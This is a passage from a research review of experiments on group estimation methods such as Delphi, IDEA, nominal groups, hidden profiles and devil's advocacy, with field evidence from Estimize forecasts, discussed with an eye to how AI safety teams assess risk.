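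Discussion made answers within a group more alike but pushed different groups' answers further apart, so the groups' errors could still cancel out when the researchers averaged across them. Five revised answers, each from a different group, were more accurate together than the first answers of the whole auditorium. A single discussion in one large room would presumably have lost this advantage. A single group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first answers, and two groups' agreed answers together were no more accurate than the average of their ten members' first answers. The experiment therefore supports running several separate discussions more than it supports letting one committee talk before anyone writes anything down.

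Later evidence is more favorable to the single group. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 500 people in chatrooms of four. On a standardized scale, the agreed answers had an average error of 0.72, compared with 1.18 for the mean of each group's first answers. Members contributed about equally, so the gain didn't come from one knowledgeable person dominating the discussion.

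The researchers then tested two ways for groups to discuss a question. They told a random half of 60 new groups to share their first guesses and combine them in any way they liked, and the other half to break each question into parts and estimate those. For instance, to guess the number of steps inside the Obelisk in Buenos Aires, a group might compare it to a 20-story building and allow 15 steps per floor, which gives 300 (the right answer is 206). The groups that broke questions down were more accurate. Their agreed answers beat 73% of their members' first guesses, compared with 63% in the groups that combined guesses. The difference in error was only about a quarter of a standard deviation and barely reached statistical significance. In a third experiment, with 160 people, breaking questions down helped groups more than it helped people working alone.

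These experiments don't compare talking with only seeing numbers, because even the groups that combined numbers could chat. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), by some of the same researchers, makes that comparison with AI models instead of people. Small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimated the number of disks in a jar from 14 photographs. The models became more accurate after seeing one another's numbers, and more accurate still after exchanging short messages. Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing by talking. The models that talked had up to ten rounds to reconsider, while those that saw only numbers revised once, so extra time may explain part of the difference. The result is also weak evidence about human committees, because it comes from small language models.

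Sharing reasons can also make a group's judgment worse. In *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2025) built a model in which discussion usually improves a majority vote because people learn what others know. In the exceptions they found, discussion hurt because the group gave even more weight to evidence that was already widespread. For example, ten people who have read the same report can become more convinced by repeating it to each other.

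### From trivia to expert judgment

Experimenters like general-knowledge questions because they can look up the answers, which a committee estimating the risk from a future AI system can't do. Experiments on students are good evidence that a group can converge without its average getting closer to the truth. They are also good evidence that seeing a number moves people's estimates toward it and makes them more confident. There is no obvious reason why this wouldn't happen to experts too, though people who know a subject well do seem to give other people's answers less weight.

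The effect on accuracy is much less certain to carry over to AI safety research. People often have some sense of whether they know the answer to a trivia question, so it can help when the stubborn ones have more influence. Someone who has spent years estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe has never found out whether the estimates were accurate, so their confidence may have little to do with their accuracy. Arguments about trivia are also easier to check. Anyone can judge whether 15 steps per floor is plausible, but an argument about how a future AI system will behave can be just as persuasive even if nobody can test it. Navajas and colleagues limited their claim to general-knowledge questions on which people can easily judge the group's choice and nobody votes strategically.

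The findings on skewed guesses should apply fairly directly when experts estimate how many years away something is. They apply less directly to probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, though estimates for unlikely events can still be skewed. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 20%, the average is 2.1%, nearly all of it from the 20% estimate.

Social pressure is probably stronger in a real organization than in these experiments. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately left leaders, persuasion and group pressure out of their Zurich experiment. Uncertainty should also make social influence more harmful. Deutsch and Gerard's students followed the others somewhat more often when they had to judge the lines from memory, and the harmful effects in Zurich were weaker on easier questions and among more confident people. Experts judging AI risk face far harder questions than the participants in either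 experiment did.

Colleagues also tend to share more assumptions than strangers at a public event do. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) raises the possibility that communication turns similar prior beliefs into shared confidence in a wrong answer. Researchers could randomly vary what AI safety experts see of each other's estimates and measure how much the experts revise their own. To learn whether the revisions brought the experts closer to the correct answers, the researchers would need questions whose answers become known within a reasonable time.

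## Experiments comparing Delphi, structured meetings and open discussion

Panel organizers have to choose a whole procedure, and researchers have run experiments since about 1970 comparing the accuracy of Delphi, structured meetings and ordinary discussion. Most of these experiments used small groups of students and questions with known answers, and no procedure has consistently been the most accurate.

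### Talking between two private estimates

In 1973, David Gustafson and colleagues ran one of the early experiments, comparing four ways of making estimates. Participants judged how likely it was that someone of a given height or weight was a man or a woman, according to *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* (Boje and Murnighan, 1978). Some people estimated alone, and others talked before estimating. Others wrote down an estimate, read what the rest of their group had written and estimated again, which is a minimal form of Delphi. The remaining groups wrote down estimates, talked, and then estimated again in private.

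The people who talked between two private estimates did best. When people received written feedback instead, their second estimates were no better than their first and sometimes worse. The result supports the nominal group technique, which also has people judge privately, talk, and then judge privately again. It is weaker evidence against Delphi, because Gustafson's written-feedback participants sat face to face in silence, whereas Delphi panelists never meet.

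Boje and Murnighan compared these methods using 324 students in groups of three, seven and eleven. Each student answered four questions three times and gave a fact or reason with each answer. In the nominal groups, students read out their estimates in turn and discussed them briefly between rounds. In the Delphi groups, students sat behind partitions while the experimenters copied out each student's estimates and reasons for the others to read. Some students worked alone and reconsidered their answers before each new round.

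Averaging the answers of people who had worked alone was more accurate than the nominal groups and about as accurate as Delphi. On three of the four questions, the Delphi groups' average moved away from the truth. Their average estimate of Jupiter's diameter rose from about 96,000 miles to 173,000 by the third round, while the correct figure is 86,800. Meanwhile, the Delphi students' confidence across all four questions rose from 3.5 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Some had told their groups that they had taken an astronomy course or handled money in a bank, and Boje and Murnighan suspected that such claims raised confidence even when the information was wrong.

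The experiment has weaknesses. It had at most seven groups of each size for each procedure. The "groups" of people working alone were random draws from a pool of 70 students, which made their averages look steadier than those of real groups. The solitary students' average for Jupiter also moved in the wrong direction, though by much less. Still, two of the questions were adapted from Gustafson's, and the nominal groups did worst, whereas his had done best, so any advantage discussion gave in 1973 was evidently not very robust.

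Structured methods have a better record at producing ideas. Boje and Murnighan describe a 1974 experiment in which Andrew Van de Ven had groups write a job description for dormitory counselors. Delphi groups produced much richer descriptions than groups that just talked, and about as many ideas as nominal groups. Van de Ven and Delbecq also found that members of nominal groups were the most satisfied with the process. A safety team listing the ways a new model could fail might therefore do well to start in silence, though it would still need to estimate how likely each failure is.

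### Counting wins

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999), the best-known review of this research, counted the studies in which each procedure was more accurate or otherwise better. Delphi beat a plain average of individuals' answers in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures.

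Delphi's five wins and one loss against meetings could plausibly be luck. If Delphi were no better than a meeting and each untied study were a coin toss, Delphi would win at least five out of six 11% of the time. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) removed two studies that hadn't measured accuracy on numerical questions. That left three wins, one loss and two ties, and chance would produce a result at least that good 31% of the time. Delphi's twelve wins and two losses against plain averages are stronger evidence, since chance would produce a result at least that good less than 1% of the time. Counts like these also give a small study as much weight as a large one, and they leave out unpublished experiments.

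Rowe and Wright warned that laboratory Delphis differ from the original idea in important ways, such as how much the panelists know and what feedback they get. Delphi was meant for experts who each know something the others don't. Students guessing almanac figures have little to teach each other, so laboratory tests could easily underrate the method. They could also overrate it, because a real panel takes months and people lose interest. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, adds that few validation studies existed and that many left out conditions that readers would need to know.

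Fred Woudenberg was more skeptical of Delphi in a 1991 review. According to Graefe and Armstrong, he found that it had only a slight advantage over unstructured meetings.

Even when structured procedures do better, the margin can be small. *Improving deliberation* describes a test by the psychologist Janet Sniezek in which groups forecast sales. Compared with averaging the members' forecasts, Delphi cut the error by 2.3% and a discussion aimed at consensus cut it by 0.8%. Letting one member's forecast stand for the group cut it by 7.5%. Using the forecast of each group's most accurate member would have cut it by 11.6%, but a group can't know for certain who that is until the actual sales are known.

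Newer protocols haven't been decisively tested either. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, discuss IDEA and two other protocols that organizers often use for technical risks. In SHELF, experts discuss the question and try to agree on a joint answer. Cooke's classical model requires no discussion and gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. Hanea, Hemming and Nane knew of no well-powered experiment comparing the three protocols or testing how much the facilitator matters, although both IDEA and SHELF depend on a facilitator.

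### Four procedures on the same ten questions

Graefe and Armstrong's experiment is one of the cleaner comparisons. They randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, mostly of four to six people, with eleven groups for each procedure. Every group answered the same ten questions, such as what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000, given that the figure in 1900 was 4.1%.

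Besides Delphi, nominal groups and open meetings, the experiment included prediction markets, in which people trade contracts whose final value depends on the right answer. Traders buy if they think the current price is too low and sell if they think it is too high. The last price serves as the group's estimate. Traders in this experiment used play money and got small cash prizes for doing well.

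| Procedure | Average error (percentage points) | Questions on which it clearly beat open meetings | Questions on which it clearly lost to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Open meeting | 7.21 | – | – |

Delphi's error was 22% lower than that of the open meetings, a large enough improvement to matter if it is real. The overall differences between the four procedures weren't statistically significant, but with eleven groups per procedure, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of that size. Delphi was the only procedure that did significantly better over all ten questions than the average of its members' first answers. For nominal groups and markets, most of the benefit came from averaging several people's answers.

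The markets' poor results suggest that people may need more information from each other than a price. Traders could move the price but couldn't explain why, while the Delphi students saw every estimate and confidence interval in their group, along with any comments. But each market had only about six traders, all novices, and the method normally relies on many more people, so these results are weak evidence about large markets.

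Open meetings would probably have done worse in an office. No participant was another's boss, and Graefe and Armstrong expected meetings to do worse where there is a hierarchy. Even so, students in open meetings had the least confidence in their group's answers. Those in Delphi groups had the most, although they also reported the most disagreement. On nearly every other measure, students rated nominal groups most favorably. Satisfaction may matter to an organizer, since people who dislike a procedure may not act on its result, but it is no guide to accuracy. Boje and Murnighan's students had also liked nominal groups best, and those groups gave the worst answers.

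### Testing IDEA on questions that resolve

IDEA puts a discussion between two private estimates, as Gustafson's best procedure did. *EFTE* (1985), a Delphi variant, uses the same sequence and is named for its steps of estimate, feedback, talk and estimate. It was meant for complex tasks where social interaction causes little trouble.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA by asking 76 people, mostly with a background in ecology, to predict 14 things about Australia's Great Barrier Reef. One was how many crown-of-thorns starfish observers would count at a particular reef per two-minute tow behind a boat. Monitoring programs later supplied 13 of the answers.

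Participants gave a best estimate, a lower and an upper bound, and their confidence that the truth lay between the bounds. The researchers rescaled the intervals to 80% confidence, so a well-calibrated person's intervals should contain the truth about 80% of the time. They then split the participants at random into eight groups and sent each group a graph of its members' answers without names. For ten days a facilitator circulated comments by email and asked people with unusually high or low answers to explain them. Fifty-eight people stayed for the second round.

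To compare errors across different units, Hemming and colleagues rescaled the answers to each question so that the lowest best estimate became 0 and the highest became 1. The error on a question is then

|log₁₀((truth + 1) / (estimate + 1))|,

which is 0 for a perfect answer and about 0.3 for the worst possible one. The table gives medians of the errors averaged over the questions.

| Measure | Before discussion | After discussion |
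|---|---|---|
| Error of the typical participant | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error of the typical group's average | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Share of truths inside the typical group's 80% intervals | 69% | 77% |

Averaging the first answers within each group cut the error by about a quarter before any discussion. Discussion cut the groups' error by roughly another sixth. Calibration improved by one correct interval out of 13, and the intervals didn't get wider. Pooling all 58 people gave no better results than a typical group of five to nine, so a small panel would have been enough here.

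Discussion had a clearer effect on individuals than on groups. When people changed a best estimate, they typically got closer to the truth two times out of three. When a group's average changed, it got closer only 52% of the time. This is what one would expect if part of the individual gain came from people moving toward an average that hardly improved.

Some of the largest improvements came from correcting misreadings of the question. One participant first answered 60 starfish per tow, then called this an error during the discussion and changed it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Catching such mistakes is useful, but participants might have caught some of them by rereading the question on their own. There was no control group that answered twice without feedback, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the discussion.

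The reef study also gives some reason not to rely on status when deciding whose judgment to follow. Neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own knowledge predicted accuracy. When asked to name experts, participants suggested 85 men and 37 women, but the women who took part were on average slightly more accurate and much better calibrated. The gender difference could be partly chance, because the study had 76 people and many characteristics to compare. The finding that experience didn't predict accuracy is better supported, because it held across five subject areas and agrees with earlier studies of experts.

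A much larger set of IDEA data comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency, IARPA, started in 2011. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues analyzed answers from 150 people, ranging from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts. Working in groups of about ten, the participants answered 155 yes-or-no questions over four years, such as whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. They gave a probability, discussed the question online and then gave a second probability in private.

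Hanea and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Someone who gave Öcalan's release a 30% chance would score 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 when it didn't happen. If discussion had persuaded them to say 15%, they would have scored 0.045. Most of the people who changed their forecasts improved their average score. They also became more confident, giving narrower ranges around their probabilities.

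People's confidence in these data had no reliable connection with their accuracy, so the narrower ranges are not in themselves a good sign. But Hanea and colleagues also found that the correlation between members' answers, once the outcomes were taken into account, was effectively the same before and after discussion. This is good for averaging, because each person's errors get smaller without becoming more alike. It is probably the best evidence in this literature that people can talk between estimates without losing the benefit of averaging.

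This finding needs further evidence before it is applied to a company safety team. Like the reef study, the tournament had no control group that reconsidered their answers without discussion. Hanea and colleagues also left open whether the benefits would last where people seek status or guard information. Employees deciding whether their company can release a model have more reason to do both than the tournament's volunteers did.

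### What makes people change their answers

Ideally, a procedure would lead people to change their estimates more the further off they were. In the reef study, people's accuracy in the first round did not correlate with how much they later changed their estimates.

Boje and Murnighan suggested that the least accurate members of their groups may have had the most influence. The partitions between the Delphi students would not necessarily have prevented this, because the students could claim expertise in their written reasons, just as members of the nominal groups could aloud.

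Feedback that includes people's reasons ought to work better than feedback that gives only numbers. A panelist who sees only that the median is 10% can move toward it or ignore it, but one who also reads that the median rests on a single test can ask whether the test was any good. Hanea and colleagues cite a growing body of work suggesting that feedback needs to include people's reasoning for judgments to really improve. In their own data, people who posted more comments and shared more links had better scores. Discussion may have made them better, or keen and knowledgeable people may both forecast well and post a lot.

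But Boje and Murnighan's Delphi groups saw a reason for every estimate and still went badly wrong about Jupiter. A reason is only as good as the knowledge behind it, and perhaps none of those students knew much about Jupiter. The case for exchanging reasons is strongest on questions where panelists know different things and can check what others tell them. On many questions about AI risk, panelists know different things but can't check each other's claims.

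How much people's views differ before discussion also matters. In 1932 Arthur Jenness had students guess the number of beans in a bottle, alone and then in groups of three. After discussion, most students in groups with varied first guesses got closer to the truth. Most students did not get closer in groups that Jenness had formed from people who already agreed, or when they reconsidered without any discussion.

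People can also revise too little. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of groupthink in the reef study, but participants tended to stick to their first answers. The typical participant changed only three of 13 best estimates, though participants were more willing to adjust their intervals. Writing an answer down may have made them reluctant to drop it, as it seems to have done with Deutsch and Gerard's students. An organizer could reduce this a little by handing out a blank form for the second round, as Hemming and colleagues did, so that nobody has to cross out an old number.

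### Agreement that nobody reached

A panel's answers can also converge without anyone changing their mind, if the panelists with extreme answers drop out. Suppose ten panelists put the chance of some accident at 5, 10, 10, 15, 15, 20, 20, 25, 60 and 80%. The organizer asks the two with the highest estimates to justify them, but both are busy and don't return the second questionnaire. If everyone else repeats their first answer, the range shrinks from 75 percentage points to 20, and the average falls from 26% to 15%. In a report that compares the two rounds, the panel will seem to have converged on a low risk.

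This is a particular danger for Delphi because the people who disagree most have to write the explanations. Dropout can be substantial even in a short exercise. In the reef study, 18 of the 76 participants withdrew between rounds, mostly because they were too busy.

Hemming and colleagues handled dropouts well. When they compared the groups before and after discussion, they counted only people who answered in both rounds, so departures couldn't produce a false improvement. The first-round answers of those who left were no less accurate or well calibrated than the rest. Adding those answers to the final averages made the results slightly worse, because they hadn't gone through the discussion. An organizer who can't rule out that people left because they disagreed should publish the average with and without the dropouts' answers.

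Organizers can also create agreement through the rule for when to stop. Boje and Murnighan describe a form of Delphi in which organizers send out more questionnaires as long as substantial disagreement remains, and the version in Sniezek's test continued until the group reached a consensus. Under such a rule, the final round will show agreement almost by definition. Panelists who realize that the questionnaires will continue until the group agrees also have a good reason to give in, even if they are anonymous. Fixing the number of rounds in advance removes that incentive. IDEA, for example, stops after the second estimate.

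## Experiments on unshared information and assigned dissent

Averaging private answers works well when each person has a rough idea of the whole answer, but badly when each person knows only part of the evidence and the evidence they all share favors the wrong option. Psychologists call this kind of task a hidden profile, because the group can find the best option only by combining facts that different members hold.

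### Facts that only one member knows

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) explains the problem through an example in which three people have to choose between two candidates. Seven facts favor candidate A, four favor candidate B, and all eleven are equally convincing. Everyone knows the four facts in B's favor, but each person knows only three of the seven in A's.

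| Member | Facts known for A | Facts known for B | Private choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 | A |

If the three vote in secret, B wins three to nothing, which is the wrong result even though nobody pressured or copied anyone. If they share everything they know, each member learns four new facts in A's favor and none in B's, so A should win.

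A safety team could easily end up in this position. Suppose everyone has read the same reassuring evaluation report. One engineer also saw the model behave oddly in a test, another knows a contractor skipped some of the checks, and a third noticed that the model seems to recognize the test questions. Each worry looks minor next to the report, so three sealed estimates would all be reassuring.

Stasser and Titus had groups of four students at Miami University choose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. The researchers told the students that other members might have information they lacked, and each student privately wrote down a first choice before the discussion. When all four members had read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When each member had read about only two of A's good points, 18% of 38 groups chose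 A.

Discussion did little to correct the students' first impressions. In one version, the material each member read favored B, and the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterward. Across all versions, 52 of the 56 groups that reached a decision chose a candidate who had led or tied for the lead in the members' private first choices.

Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each person in the three-person example has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to one person then comes up 30% of the time, but a fact known to all three comes up 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. On average the group hears about 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A, so B stays slightly ahead even though nobody is biased. People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, which helps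 B further.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a meta-analysis. Groups mentioned more of the facts that everyone knew than of those that only one member knew, by two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared facts made better decisions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found a similar pattern in groups of three that tried to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

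### Hearing preferences before facts

Many meetings start with everyone saying where they stand. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, tested whether this makes a hidden profile harder to solve. Their first three experiments involved no real discussion. Participants read partial information about job candidates, and some also saw made-up preferences attributed to the other group members. Everyone then received the information the other members had.

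People who had heard the others' preferences were less likely to find the best candidate, although they had the same facts to work with. Jarrett (2010), in *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*, reports that a memory test suggested this was because they had paid less attention to those facts. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt ruled out the explanation that people were busy bolstering their own positions. Hearing preferences also did harm when one of the other members supposedly favored the best candidate, so people weren't just following a wrong majority.

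In the fourth experiment, 60 groups of three students held real conversations, and the groups that began by exchanging preferences again did worse. *Listen First, Comment Later*, in strategy+business, used this finding to advise managers to introduce new information at the start of a meeting and hold opinions until the end.

If the facilitator shows people's blind first estimates before discussion begins, they may listen less carefully to the discussion. Hiding the names might not help, since people can lose interest in the evidence once they know how the estimates are distributed.

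### Sticking to a first choice

Keeping first answers private may not stop them from biasing later judgments either. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) had students choose among three candidates for a professorship. Some read one list of facts, wrote down a preference and then read the lists of two supposed colleagues. Others received all three lists at once and made a single choice. Neither group had to discuss the candidates or defend a view in front of others. In the first group, 25% found the best candidate, compared with 78% in the second.

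Faulmüller and colleagues favor the explanation that people accept a new fact without much checking when it fits what they already think. People examine a conflicting fact more closely, so they are more likely to find something wrong with it. After a while, the evidence against their first choice looks weaker to them than the evidence for it, so they can keep that choice without being stubborn.

In another of their experiments, students read a transcript of an invented discussion that contained every relevant fact. Of those whose initial choice of candidate was wrong, 58% kept it. The figure was the same whether the other people in the transcript mostly had facts supporting that candidate or a different wrong one.

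A small calculation shows how much this could cost a group. If three people each have a 25% chance of being right and their choices are independent, a majority is right with probability

3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 16%.

If each member has a 78% chance, the same formula gives 88%. The real groups in the experiment did even worse than 16%. Each member read one list and wrote down a preference before the group met, and only one group in 15 chose the best candidate.

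The comparison between 25% and 78% comes from only 34 people, and it doesn't isolate the effect of writing down a first choice. The students who recorded one had also read one list before the others, under the heading "Your information." Either the writing or the reading order could have attached them to their first impression. Committee members who arrive at a meeting with partial evidence have also read their own part first, with or without a form for recording their initial judgment, so dropping the form might change very little.

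Announcing a view probably makes it even harder to give up, though these experiments don't measure by how much. Stasser and Titus suggested that group members expect one another to argue for the option they prefer. Rivalry seems to add to the problem. Faulmüller and colleagues cite work by Toma and Butera in which competing group members were more reluctant than cooperating ones to admit that their first preference was wrong. Deutsch and Gerard's students stuck to written answers that nobody collected, so some of the commitment arises even without an audience.

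The main experiments differ in whether they tested private writing or disclosure:

| Experiment | Private first choice | Disclosure of first choices | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stasser and Titus | Everyone wrote one | Only if members raised them in discussion | Who knew which facts |
| Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt | Not the point of comparison | Some people learned others' choices at the start | Disclosure |
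| Faulmüller and colleagues, individuals | Some wrote one | None | Writing a choice, together with reading in stages |

The evidence against early disclosure is stronger than the evidence against private writing. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that disclosure did harm in four experiments, including one with real groups. The evidence against private writing comes from smaller experiments that changed more than one thing at a time.

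### Disagreement that already exists

Private first choices can also show an organizer whether the group disagrees. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked students to choose one of four pilots for an airline. Each student studied part of the evidence and privately recorded a preference. The experimenters then used these preferences to form groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed.

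When all three members of a group favored the same wrong candidate, only 2 of 28 groups chose the best one. When members disagreed but none favored the best candidate, 12 of 46 groups chose correctly. When members disagreed and one favored the best candidate, 26 of 42 did. All 19 groups whose members had read all the information chose correctly.

The second of these results is surprising because none of those 12 groups contained anyone who had started with the right answer, so their members must have found it by talking. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and they mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. One group in full agreement exchanged preferences and made its choice without mentioning any facts.

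The benefit of disagreement among people who were all wrong barely reached statistical significance. The experimenters also couldn't randomly assign people to prefer the right candidate, so groups with a member who preferred that candidate may also have had a more capable member. Still, the disagreement itself probably helped, because it is hard to explain otherwise why three people who were wrong in different ways would outperform three who were wrong in the same way.

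The findings that disagreement helps and that hearing about preferences hurts are compatible if people who disagree have a reason to keep talking, while people who hear everyone's verdict first pay less attention to the discussion. The pilot experiment didn't separate these effects, because members could state their preferences whenever they liked. But it does suggest that an organizer can use the first answers to bring together people who disagree without reading those answers out at the start of the meeting.

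### Critics on assignment

When everyone agrees, a group can appoint someone to disagree. A devil's advocate criticizes the plan the group favors. In dialectical inquiry, someone also develops a rival plan from opposing assumptions, and the group debates both plans.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis is a standard reference for the claim that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve decisions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also summarized earlier research as showing that both improve group performance compared with relying on unchallenged expert advice. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of the techniques since 1969. The experiments, which mostly used students and left out leadership, favored devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies, mostly of practicing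 managers, supported dialectical inquiry. I expect the experiments isolate cause and effect better, but a student group without a boss is a poor model of an executive meeting.

Schwenk's comparison was with no organized criticism, so it doesn't show whether an assigned critic is as useful as someone who really disagrees. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested this by keeping the criticism the same and changing only whether the critic seemed sincere. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes one experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that the experimenters had written in advance but attributed to other group members. Two of these supposed members agreed with the participant that the amount should be low, and a third argued for a high one. Some participants believed that the third member meant it,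 and others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Although the devil's advocate made the same arguments as the authentic dissenter, the devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with, and varied whether participants knew what the devil's advocate really thought. The authentic dissenter did better than every version of the devil's advocate, including one who was known to hold the assigned view, so criticism is apparently less effective when people see it as a role, even if they know the critic is sincere.

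People have a sensible reason to discount a devil's advocate's criticism. A colleague who objects on her own initiative risks annoying the others, so her objection is some evidence that she has seen a real problem. A devil's advocate would have objected to any plan, just as the third person in the urn game would have said "red" whatever ball they drew. The fact that the advocate objected is therefore no evidence of a problem, although the content of the objection still might be. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth adds that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

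Real disagreement also did better among working adults. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others had a dissenting member, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they favor, and real disagreement prevented this more effectively than the devil's advocate did. The experiment measured how people searched for information, not how well they decided.

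An assigned critic can still be useful. If everyone honestly agrees, there is no authentic dissenter to invite, but a critic who looks for problems may find a fact that nobody would otherwise have mentioned. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that teams using devil's advocacy made better decisions than teams that discussed freely, though they also had more personal friction, and the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that a formal advocacy procedure made groups discuss more information. But according to Faulmüller and colleagues, the groups' decisions didn't improve, perhaps because members still judged the new facts in light of their initial preferences.

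An assigned critic may work best alongside real disagreement. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when their members disagreed at the start and they also used a devil's advocate.

### When to show estimates and whom to ask for criticism

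If members hold different evidence, the facilitator should share that evidence with the group before showing anyone's estimate. One way is to ask each person in advance for evidence that others may not have seen, then circulate a combined list without recommendations. Members read the list, and each writes an estimate before seeing anyone else's. This resembles the condition in which 78% of Faulmüller's students chose correctly. However, everyone now relies on the same list, so a mistake in it can mislead them all.

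If the facts are too messy to circulate beforehand, the team can collect estimates before the meeting, keep them hidden until everyone has presented their evidence, and finish with a second private estimate, as IDEA does. None of these experiments tested either sequence as a whole, so both are reasonable guesses.

Early disclosure does less harm when members have seen much the same evidence. It can also help by showing whose reasoning the group should ask about. In the reef study, members of the IDEA groups saw one another's estimates before they talked, and the groups improved afterward. Hidden profiles are also an unusually hard test, because researchers design them so that the shared facts mislead. In real meetings, the unshared facts may often support what everyone already thinks. Nobody knows how often AI safety teams face a hidden profile, but asking for unshared evidence takes only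 a few minutes.

The best candidates for a red team are people who already doubt the conclusion. Sealed estimates can identify them if the facilitator knows who wrote each one. If the poll is fully anonymous, the facilitator has to ask for volunteers. The doubters don't need to be right, since the pilot groups gained from disagreement even when every member started out wrong. If nobody has doubts, the team can look for someone outside the group who does, or assign a critic and give that person time and access to the raw test results. An assigned critic should look for evidence to show the others that they can check, because colleagues can dismiss an argument from someone playing a part more easily than a test log they haven't seen.

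## Field evidence from analysts, drug panels and peer review

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or volunteers with little at stake. Researchers have also studied financial forecasters, medical experts and scientific reviewers who followed procedures at work that hid or revealed other people's judgments. These people had more reason to care about the result, but researchers could randomize the procedure in only some settings and often had no right answer to compare the judgments with.

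### Earnings forecasts on Estimize

Estimize is a website where anyone can forecast a company's quarterly earnings per share (its profit divided by its number of shares). The company later announces the actual figure, which shows how far off each forecast was. In the site's early years, users could open a page showing the current average and all the individual forecasts before making their own.

In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) used the site's records to see who had opened that page. A third of the 2,516 users in their sample were financial professionals. Users who looked at the page stayed closer to the average and were individually more accurate. But the average of the forecasts made without looking was closer to the truth for 59% of 2,127 earnings announcements. This comparison can't establish that looking at the page caused these differences, because people may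 look mainly when they know little about a company.

Da and Huang therefore ran a randomized experiment with Estimize in 2015. They picked companies at random and hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen visitors to those companies' pages. These blind users could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. They paired each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by a user who could see everything, and analyzed the 103 announcements with at least 15 such pairs.

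Individual users who could see the other forecasts were more accurate by about a fifth of a cent per share, but the average forecast of users who couldn't see them was closer to the truth in 62 of the 103 cases. The forecasts of users who could see the others had an 11% smaller standard deviation, and this loss of variety usually outweighed the gain in individual accuracy.

Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for the 62 wins. A plain sign test, which treats each announcement as a coin toss, gives about 0.02. This is still decent evidence that hiding the forecasts helped, but much weaker.

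The size of the benefit is also uncertain. After blind users submitted a forecast, the site showed them everyone else's, and they could revise their own. In a pilot with 13 companies, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies and less accurate for two. But most of those ten differences were tiny, such as a hundredth of a cent for Apple, while the revised average was almost three cents closer for the drug company Gilead. Over all 13 companies, the two averages were off by the same amount, about 22.9 cents per share.

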